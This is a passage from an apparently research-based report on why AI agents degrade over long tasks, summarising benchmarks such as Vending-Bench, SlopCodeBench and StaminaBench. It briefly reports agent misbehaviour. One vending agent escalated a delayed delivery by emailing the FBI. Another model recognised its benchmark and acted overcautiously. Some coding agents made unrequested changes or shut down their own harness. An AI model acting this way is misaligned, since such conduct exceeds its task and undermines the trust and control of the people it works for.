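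Repeated runs provide more direct evidence that tasks differ in this way. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task at its 50% horizon, all six of METR's runs would have the same result on about one task in 32. They had the same result on about two in three, split evenly between successes and failures.

Multiplied errors therefore explain less of the fall. When an agent fails the same task six times out of six, it most likely lacks an ability the task requires. Small errors could accumulate to produce that result only if the risk on that task were too high for them to count as small. They better explain the remaining third of tasks, where the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

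### Lengthening the same task

Researchers can separate length from difficulty by adding steps to one kind of task. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine models and 10,664 runs. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were small or dated by 2026 standards. Their success rates are therefore a poor guide to current agents, and the shape of the decline is more informative.

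Mittal used four families of artificial tasks, each with a program that knows the right answer:

- In Ledger, the agent keeps track of several account balances through a series of operations and then reports one of them.
- In Refchain, it follows the value of one variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractions.
- In Cipher, it applies a series of edits to a short string, in order.
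- In ToolQA, it follows a hidden chain of nodes to a target. It has to inspect each node to learn where the next one is, so it can't plan the route in advance.

For each of the 36 combinations of nine models and four families, Mittal tested whether success fell geometrically (as $p^H$ does), in a straight line, or at a threshold. The geometric curve fit best in 28 cases. The other eight followed a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. The geometric curve may still fit poorly in the 28 cases, because it was compared with only two alternatives and each combination had at most five lengths to fit.

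ToolQA, the most agent-like of the four families, shows the problem. These are the success rates of five of the models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

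Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at eight steps. If its per-step reliability were constant, it would have succeeded in about 76% at sixteen steps, but it succeeded in only 13%. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell, so they are rough estimates. That may be why Qwen2.5-7B appears to improve between four steps and sixteen. But chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Qwen2.5-72B's.

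Mittal also tried to find out whether the number of steps or the amount of text causes the decline. In the natural condition, used for the three families other than ToolQA, the agent received one operation per turn and kept the full history. In the compressed condition it received the same operations over the same number of turns, but with a shortened history and a record of the current state. In the padded condition all the operations arrived in a single prompt. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural condition, 0.50 in the compressed one and 0.67 in the padded one. (The difference between natural and padded was not statistically significant.)

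Since shortening the history made the decline steeper, Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, rather than the length of the context. The result counts against the idea that these agents failed because they had too much to read. However, compressing the history also removed the agent's earlier working, so it changed what the agent knew as well as how much it had to read.

In Ledger, one wrong balance can make every later balance wrong, so average accuracy per step would fall even if the hazard rate (the chance of an error given that none has happened yet) were constant. Mittal reports that average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of the longer runs to 44% in the last third and concludes that the hazard rate rises, but a constant hazard rate could also produce this fall. Because errors carry forward, the overall average of 61% can't serve as $p$ either. It would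 give a success rate of 2% after eight steps, whereas Mittal projects 42%. The sudden drops in ToolQA are better evidence that the hazard rate was rising.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, 2026) tested more recent models, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, on web browsing, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it. Buying headphones for less than $200 on a shopping site has a length of eight, however many actions an agent takes. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks into one. For web browsing and operating-system commands, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved.

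In all four settings, success held up or declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply. A geometric curve has the opposite shape, with its steepest fall at the start. The lengths at which the drop came varied widely, very early for web tasks and later for databases and operating systems. Wang and colleagues give exact figures for the robot arms, apparently from 27 attempts per level:

| Level | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
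| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93% | 96% |
| 2 | 41% | 26% |
| 3 | 26% | 11% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% |

If the levels correspond to one, two, three and four subtasks, multiplying GPT-5-mini's 93% by itself for each added subtask would give 86%, 79% and 74% at the higher levels. The actual rates are far lower. One reason is that a combined task contains problems its parts don't. In one failed run, the agent's plan sent an arm to pick up a second cube while the arm was still holding the first. The agent also had to write the entire plan before the arms moved, so it had no chance to see a mistake and correct it. A coding agent does have that chance, because it reads the result of each command.

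Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Environment | A database changes and the agent keeps using the old column names |
| Instruction | The agent overlooks the exception in "except those of mine" |
| False assumption | The agent invents a name and email address to fill in a form |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
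| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent breaks an early rule that is still in its context window |
| History error accumulation | The agent builds every later result on a table that wrongly includes deleted records |
| Memory limitation | The agent loses early observations because the record no longer fits |

A language model assigned the categories, and it agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 40 runs. Planning errors were the most common, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. (A chart caption in the paper attributes these figures to two older models.) History error accumulation, the category closest to compounding mistakes, accounted for 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. The true share is probably higher, because a judge looking for the immediate cause of a failure could easily miss an early mistake that led to it. But many of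 these failures seem to come from one bad decision about how to approach the task, which is hard to call a small error.

### What the formula leaves out

For coding, the most important omission from $p^H$ is repair. In that formula, every error is fatal, but a programmer who makes a typing mistake sees an error message and fixes it. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right and catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, so its 50% horizon grows tenfold, from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes mistakes just as often. Kwa and colleagues listed greater reliability and self-awareness among the causes of progress up to early 2025, alongside better reasoning and tool use.

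Agents can repair some mistakes more easily than others. A compiler will reject a missing bracket immediately. But if the agent has misread tally's manual and thinks that an average should count empty cells as zero, it will probably write a test based on the same misreading, and the faulty code will pass. Mittal's Ledger and Cipher tasks give the agent no error messages, so $p^H$ fits them much better than it fits ordinary programming.

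The formula also treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose an agent gets each of 99 steps right 99.9% of the time and one more step right half the time. Its overall chance of success is 45%, almost the same as if it were 99.2% reliable at all 100 steps. We can tell the two cases apart by looking at where repeated runs fail, since most failures would occur at the hard step if there is one and would be scattered across the task if the steps are equally hard. If there is one hard step, making the agent more reliable at the others would raise its overall chance to 50% at most.

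Finally, errors may not be independent. An agent that has made one mistake may be more likely to make another, for instance because its context now contains its own faulty work. The hazard rate would then rise during a run, and success on long tasks would fall faster than $p^H$ predicts. Success can also fall more slowly than predicted if the agent repairs its mistakes or if the set of tasks mixes easy and hard ones. These effects can partly cancel, so results may lie close to a geometric curve even when none of the formula's assumptions hold.

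## Does an agent get worse during a run?

Many agents in 2025 got worse during a run. In controlled experiments, a longer context made models less accurate even when they could recite everything they needed. Models that answered without reasoning first also made more mistakes if their context already contained mistakes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, avoided this in the one experiment that tested them for it. By September 2026, the best agents could run a simulated business for a year with no visible decline. The effect of compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, is harder to measure because the summary shortens the context and removes information at the same time.

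A longer context, lost information and the agent's own mistakes would each produce a different pattern of decline. In the tally example, the context window fills at step 100, and compaction then cuts the record to 10,000 tokens. If context length causes the decline, the agent's work should get worse up to step 100, improve right after compaction, and get worse again as the window refills. If lost information causes it, the work should get worse just after each compaction. If mistakes cause it, the decline should start with a mistake, whenever that happens, and a run without mistakes should show no decline.

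### More text around the same problem

The cleanest way to test the effect of length is to add irrelevant text to an otherwise unchanged problem. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between each problem's facts and its question. They separately asked each model to recite the problem word for word, to check that it could still find the facts. Llama-3.1-8B perfectly recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24.2%.

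The filler in this test consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. It also fell when they moved the facts to the end, right beside the question. Finally, they hid the filler so that the model could read only the facts and the question, as in the short version, but with a gap of 30,000 positions between them, and accuracy still fell. Du and colleagues think the cause is how models learn to handle positions in a text during training.

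The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. (Du and colleagues could hide the filler only from models whose weights they could download.)

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, hidden filler | GPT-4o, blank spaces | Gemini 2.0, blank spaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding three variables | 97% → 47% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| School maths | 86% → 67% | 88% → 81% | 83% → 89% |
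| Multiple choice | 63% → 42% | 82% → 81% | 82% → 78% |
| Short programs | 57% → 7% | 68% → 65% | 86% → 84% |

The commercial models were much more robust. A Claude model lost 68 points on multiple choice but no more than 6 on anything else. The Claude model's published figures for adding variables and for short programs are identical, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake.

The experiment establishes that length alone can make a model perform worse, even without distraction or forgetting. But the models tested are all old now, and 30,000 tokens is a small part of what a coding agent reads. If length still reduced performance as much as it did for Llama, an agent with 200,000 tokens in its window could hardly program at all.

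Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested agents on live websites. They split each task into two halves, with the second depending on the first. For example, the agent first looks for hotels near a certain airport and later has to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated browsing between the halves, bringing the context to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of tasks with nothing inserted and 2.7% at 150,000 tokens. The completion rate of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell less, from 46.2% to 21.2%, so the often-repeated fall from 40–50% to under 10% is the worst case.

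Inserting unrelated browsing changed more than the length of the context. The agent then started on the last page of the unrelated task instead of the page where the first half had ended, and it had to work out from its history which site to go back to. The inserted records also contained other goals that it could mistake for its own. The mix of failures showed no clear trend as the context grew, which suggests that the interruption may have mattered as much as the number of tokens.

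Depending on the model, these agents never got back to the right website in 40% to 72% of runs, usually because they had lost the original goal and carried on with the most recent unrelated task. In another 21% to 43% of runs, they found the right site and still failed. Albayaydh and colleagues say the agents failed mainly because they lost the goal and got stuck in loops, not because they outright failed to retrieve information, but the two are harder to separate in the data. A coding agent's history is mostly about its own job, so it has fewer unrelated goals to confuse it.

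### The agent's own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates the effect of a model's mistakes from the effect of length. It starts with a task that is difficult only because it is long. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between -99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge and the words supply the plan, so the model only has to execute the plan by carrying out these simple steps correctly many times in a row.

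All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, though the total starts at zero, so that turn requires no real addition. Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69.

Sinha and colleagues then measured accuracy turn by turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This avoids the problem with Mittal's Ledger test, in which one wrong balance can make every later one wrong. Accuracy still fell in later turns.

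To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers gave the model an edited history in which a chosen share of its earlier answers were wrong, then tested it on turn 100. When the history contains no mistakes, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop as the share of planted mistakes rises must come from the mistakes. They found both effects. Larger models lost less accuracy from length, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but even these got worse as the share of planted mistakes increased.

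Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because training teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B lasted fewer than 15 turns, because that figure measures the turns before the first mistake, when there are no earlier mistakes to copy. For the same reason, it can't raise the hazard rate on a task where every mistake is fatal. It matters more in programming, where an agent repairs most of its mistakes but they remain in its context. After getting twenty commands wrong and fixing them all, an agent may be more likely to get the next one wrong, and that one might delete a file it needs.

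Reasoning removed the effect in this experiment. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of planted mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the right result, which may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern. The models also started each turn without their reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers.

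Prompting alone was less effective. Models that reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to were still affected by planted mistakes. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped some for a while, but the checks filled the context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

Reasoning also let models carry out much longer chains in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 summed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 summed 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could not sum more than six. Under the constant-reliability formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 9,800 steps.

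Agents that use reasoning models still repeat themselves in more realistic settings. In Chung and colleagues' tests, 43% of runs with the reasoning model o4-mini ended with the agent out of steps and stuck in a loop. Agents in these loops usually kept retrying the same useless action, and telling them to watch for loops rarely helped.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are loose because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its own record, or it may lack the ability to do better, in which case it would make the same mistake with an empty context.

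A mistake can also do harm by leaving the agent in a worse position, even if the agent doesn't copy it later. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared agents in simple environments where every action has a predictable result. Agents that reasoned about one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error. Agents that compared whole sequences of future actions before choosing recovered much more consistently, no matter when the first error came.

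To recover, an agent also has to notice that something is wrong. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that agents tested on ReflecTool-Bench were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones. Wang and colleagues describe failures in which each action looked reasonable but depended on an assumption the agent had never checked, such as which directory it was working in.

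### What a summary leaves out

Compaction should help with both length and mistakes, since it shortens the agent's context and can remove the record of what went wrong. Shortening the context helps in simple tests. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recital alone. With 26,250 tokens of filler, its accuracy on school maths rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, and it lasted longer before failing when it saw fewer of them.

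But it is easy to tell what to keep in these tests. Mistral was given the question before it selected facts to recite, and the adding task requires only the latest total. A harness that compacts a coding run has to select what to keep before anyone knows what the later steps will require.

Suppose each compaction of the tally run has a 95% chance (an invented figure) of preserving any given fact, independently of the others. After four compactions, each fact has an 81% chance of surviving. If the agent needs ten such facts, it has only a 13% chance of still having them all. It will look for the missing ones again only if it realises they are gone.

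Shortening an agent's history can hurt more than it helps. In Mittal's experiment, success fell faster with a shortened history than with the full one, although stronger models might write or use a summary better.

A summary can also help when the full history stays in context. Chung and colleagues had their web agents summarize at each step what mattered for the current task, and added the summary to the full history. At 150,000 tokens, this modestly improved the results of three models, even though it made the context longer. Some of a summary's benefit may therefore come from restating the goal.

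In 2026 Anthropic published a post-mortem on Claude Code, its coding agent, after weeks of complaints about declining quality. It traced the complaints to a series of changes. One reduced how much the model reasoned, and another added an instruction about verbosity that harmed its coding. A caching bug also made the model lose its earlier reasoning in the middle of a session. These changes compounded one another, so we can't tell from the complaints how much damage the bug did by itself.

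The bug can be reconciled with Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning, since those models could work out each total afresh from the words in their context. In programming, the reason for a decision may be recorded only in the agent's earlier reasoning. Suppose the agent finds that tally's join command runs out of memory unless it reads the smaller table first. If that reasoning is lost, the agent may later reverse the order to make the program tidier.

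### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) argues that full context windows did not cause its agents' failures. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. The individual jobs, such as emailing suppliers, restocking and setting prices, are easy, but most runs used around 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could keep notes. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The one human who tried the task finished with $844.

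The breakdowns usually began after a supplier confirmed an order with an arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents concluded that something was badly wrong. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. An o3-mini agent started to write its tool calls as ordinary text and did so for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. This looks a lot like self-conditioning, since each failed call in the context gave the agent another example to imitate. Few agents recovered, although one running Gemini 2.0 Flash resumed selling after it noticed the date on an email.

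Breakdowns like these can happen even with a constant hazard rate. Every order gives the agent another chance to misread a delivery date, so most runs would eventually fail. The agent's performance declines after the misreading, when one small mistake leads to hundreds of useless steps.

To test whether long inputs were to blame, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000 tokens filled up:

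| Model | Sales stop | Memory full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 102 | day 51 |
| o3-mini | day 86 | day 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | day 71 | day 57 |
| GPT-4o | day 65 | day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | day 50 | day 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | day 35 | day 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | day 25 | day 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | day 15 | day 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | day 8 | day 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.17, which Backlund and Petersson take as evidence that growing input length can't be the whole explanation. However, the figure is this low almost entirely because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model it is 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that full memory causes breakdowns, because an agent that uses few messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and break down on a later date.

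The gap between the two dates is better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up and the context stopped growing. Growing length can't explain a breakdown that late, but lost information could, because the harness was dropping the oldest messages throughout that period.

The results don't entirely rule out length as a cause either. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini agents between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory, and the agents with more memory did worse. This is weak evidence because there were only five runs per setting and the results were very uneven, but it agrees with the experiments that add filler.

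Andon Labs has since replaced the benchmark with Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now cheat the agent or go out of business. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the rankings with an average final balance of $15,515. *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the top models use their tools at a consistent rate throughout the year, "with no signs of performance degradation". That rules out the long silences and loops seen in 2025, though the agents' judgment could still get worse during a run. Some of the improvement comes from the harness, which now has better tools for notes and reminders.

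Scores now depend much more on commercial skill. Epoch AI's benchmark description, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while the older Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182.

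Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth on a benchmark in which models run a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the original paper. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, bargained weakly, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. An agent that is too cautious all year will earn little even if its work never gets worse.

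## Does an agent's own earlier code make its later work harder?

Yes, but in the most direct test the harm came from bugs and missing work the agent had left in its earlier code. When that code passed all the tests, the agent did about as well with it as with the human developers' code. Agents that keep extending their own programs make them more tangled and repetitive, and agents use more tokens when they work on messy code. Experiments so far haven't shown that this messiness makes agents fail more often, but they cover only a few changes to each program.

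An agent's performance may decline because of the code it has already written. A fresh session gives the agent an empty context window but leaves that code in place. Suppose the agent that rebuilt tally wrote a separate file reader for each of its eight commands. If a user later asks for a new file format, the agent has to find all eight readers and make the same change in each. Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts like this, which save time at first but make later changes harder.

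### Extending the same program

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do to their own code over time. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight checkpoints, and the agent receives a new specification at each one. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds matching by the code's grammatical structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that tied its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite.

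The agent starts every checkpoint in a fresh session, with only the new specification and the code it has already written, and it never sees the tests. The specifications describe what the program should do when run, so the agent chooses the internal design.

The table shows the share of the 196 checkpoints each model passed under three increasingly strict standards. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. The strictest standard also includes every test from earlier checkpoints. The study first appeared in March 2026, and the first four rows come from a later, expanded version. The last two rows come from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a ranking that includes newer models.

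| Model | Core tests | All new tests | All new and earlier tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.0% | 18.9% | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 26.0% | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | – | – |

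None of the 15 models in the study passed every test at every checkpoint of even one problem. On the strictest standard, GPT 6 Astra beats GPT 5.5 by only three checkpoints out of 196. That standard is hard to meet because a bug introduced at the second checkpoint makes the agent fail every later one until it fixes the bug, and nobody tells the agent about the bug.

Success also fell as the problems went on. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints but 35.5% of final ones, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled.

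### Erosion and verbosity

The last two columns of the table measure the quality of the code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and so rises with every "if" and every loop. Orlanski and colleagues give each function $f$ a mass that also takes account of its length in lines of source code (SLOC):

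$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines with a CC of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 together. Erosion is therefore 200 / 400 = 0.5.

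Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code}}{\text{all lines}}$$

A program counts the lines that match at least one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the code uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write one helper function and call it seven times. A blog post about the benchmark, *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, describes this habit as copying and pasting instead of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

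For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in these projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Popular projects scored about the same as obscure ones.

The comparison over time is less clear. Erosion rose in 77% of agent runs and 53% of human projects, but verbosity rose in similar shares of each, 75.5% and 68%. Erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agent runs, but the steps may not be comparable. Each agent checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while the change between two sampled versions of a mature human project could be almost any size.

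High verbosity isn't always a mistake either. Hugging Face's transformers library, one of the best-known projects in the sample, scores 0.45 because its maintainers give each family of models its own file, which repeats a lot of code.

### A hundred requests in one session

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer sequences. The agent builds a web server that stores a few kinds of record, such as users and groups, and then receives up to 100 change requests. Each request combines five changes, such as adding or renaming a field or deleting a type of record. After each request, automatically generated tests check the server against the current specification. The run ends at the first failure, unless the agent is allowed to retry. Sobal and colleagues ran seven open-weight models through 20 such sequences, using several harnesses.

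With no retries, the best combination of model and harness, GLM-5 with Mini-SWE, passed an average of 6.2 turns, including the initial build. Most other combinations averaged fewer than two. GLM-5 with another harness, OpenCode, averaged 4.5 turns without retries. With two retries per turn, its average rose to 10.7 when the feedback showed only that some test had failed, and to 57 when the feedback included the details of each failure.

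The first failures were mostly mistakes in checking data, such as a server accepting an empty value where the instructions prohibited one. Agents also mishandled renaming, failed to delete records that depended on a deleted one, and made changes nobody had asked for. One agent had to add a text field but created a fixed list of permitted values instead. When agents had up to ten retries, more of the remaining failures had nothing to do with the server's code. For instance, some agents accidentally shut down their own harness while trying to stop the server.

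Sobal and colleagues think agents probably attend less to the original instructions as the conversation grows. The benchmark can't separate this from the effect of the agent's own code, because the conversation and the program grow together. Starting a fresh session for each request would separate the two effects.

GLM-5 could average 6.2 turns even if its chance of success stayed the same throughout. That chance would be about 86% per turn, or roughly 97% for each of the five changes in a turn. At that rate, it would almost never reach turn 100.

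### Worse code or harder requests?

SlopCodeBench can't show by itself that bad structure causes the falling success rate, because later checkpoints may be harder anyway. Matching code by its grammatical structure, for example, is much harder than searching for exact text. Later checkpoints also have more existing features that the agent can break.

The benchmark's data give little support to the idea that erosion causes failure. The correlation between a program's erosion and success at the next checkpoint was practically zero (−0.02), and the strongest correlation using other versions of the erosion formula was −0.14. The program's length predicted failure better (−0.21), but programs get longer as the requests get harder, so this doesn't show that length is the cause. Erosion weakly predicted a higher cost at the next checkpoint (0.17).

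A better test is to change the code's structure and keep the requests the same. Orlanski and colleagues came close to this when they gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt, which told them to avoid faults such as huge functions and heavy nesting. The table compares the results with those from the standard prompt.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | All new tests | All new and earlier tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
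| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 26.0% → 23.5% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 23.5% → 25.5% | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 28.1% → 24.0% | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The anti-slop prompt made the code much cleaner. Code from GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the average human project, but neither model passed more checkpoints on the strictest standard. On the new tests alone, GPT 5.4 did slightly better and the other two models did somewhat worse. A second prompt, which asked for a plan before any code, had similar but smaller effects on quality. Both prompts mainly improved the code's initial quality. In most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, although GPT 5.4's improved over time with the anti-slop prompt.

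This is evidence against poor code structure as the main cause of failure, but the prompt may have changed more than structure. It also told agents to avoid unusual defensive checks, and agents that followed this too strictly might have left out error handling that the hidden tests require. Those omissions could have offset any benefit from cleaner code.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, avoided this problem by changing the code before the agent started work. They work at SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality. They took six software projects and used agents to make a messier version of three and a cleaner version of the other three, checking that each program still behaved the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version.

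The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean code and 92.1% on the messy code. On clean code it used 7% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The change in token use varied a lot between tasks. One task took 35% fewer input tokens after the cleanup had split two enormous functions into named helpers, because the agent could search for the right one by name. Another took 8% more because the cleanup had spread the surrounding code over more functions. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 changes proposed by agents, similarly found that agents took more turns and read more when they reviewed unhealthy code, though they did not make more comments.

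The unchanged pass rate is more credible because it was reported by a company that sells code-quality tools and would probably have preferred to find a difference. But more than 90% of tests passed on both versions, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal one. Each task was also a single change, so any extra difficulty had no chance to build up.

### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The request, the model and the hidden tests were the same both times, and every attempt began in a fresh session, so any consistent difference in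 results must come from the code.

Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are the average success rates across the ten combinations, counting only the tests for the new change:

| Starting point | First change | Second change | Third change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' earlier code | 41.5% | 39.1% | 52.1% |
| Agent's own earlier code | 43.2% | 35.1% | 44.9% |

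Both rows start from the same code for the first change, so the difference there is due to chance. Agents did worse with their own code by 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third. Scores in the bottom row still rise because the third change happened to be easier, which hides the growing harm from the agent's earlier work.

The gap widened when earlier tests also had to pass. Agents then succeeded on 33.6% of later changes when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% when they started from their own.

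To find out why, Pan and colleagues ran the tests for the earlier changes on the agent's earlier code, which failed them in 68% of cases. Agents that started from such code almost never fixed it, which is unsurprising because they couldn't see the failing tests and hadn't been asked to fix it. Their success rate on the new task was also 7.6 points lower. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. When the next request called for something similar, the agent copied its faulty method and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, it copied their method and succeeded.

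"Faulty code" here includes several kinds of failure. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous request, so the next attempt started with a feature missing. In another 26%, the code lacked a name or function that the tests used, though in some of these the agent may just have chosen a different name. When the earlier code ran but gave wrong results, performance on the new task still dropped by 4.4 points.

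In the remaining 32% of cases, the agent's earlier code passed all its tests, and the disadvantage nearly vanished. Agents passed both the new and the earlier tests 56.6% of the time when building on their own code and 54.3% when building on the developers'. On the new tests alone, they did 1.4 points worse with their own code, but the 95% interval runs from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better, so poor structure could still make later work slightly harder.

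One of the failures shows how a change can pass its tests and still cause trouble. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which had dropped a function the program used. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places that the task needed. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. By the third change, the file contained newer code that relied on the developers' replacement, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. (The developers had written that newer code, so an agent working entirely alone might not have run into this problem.)

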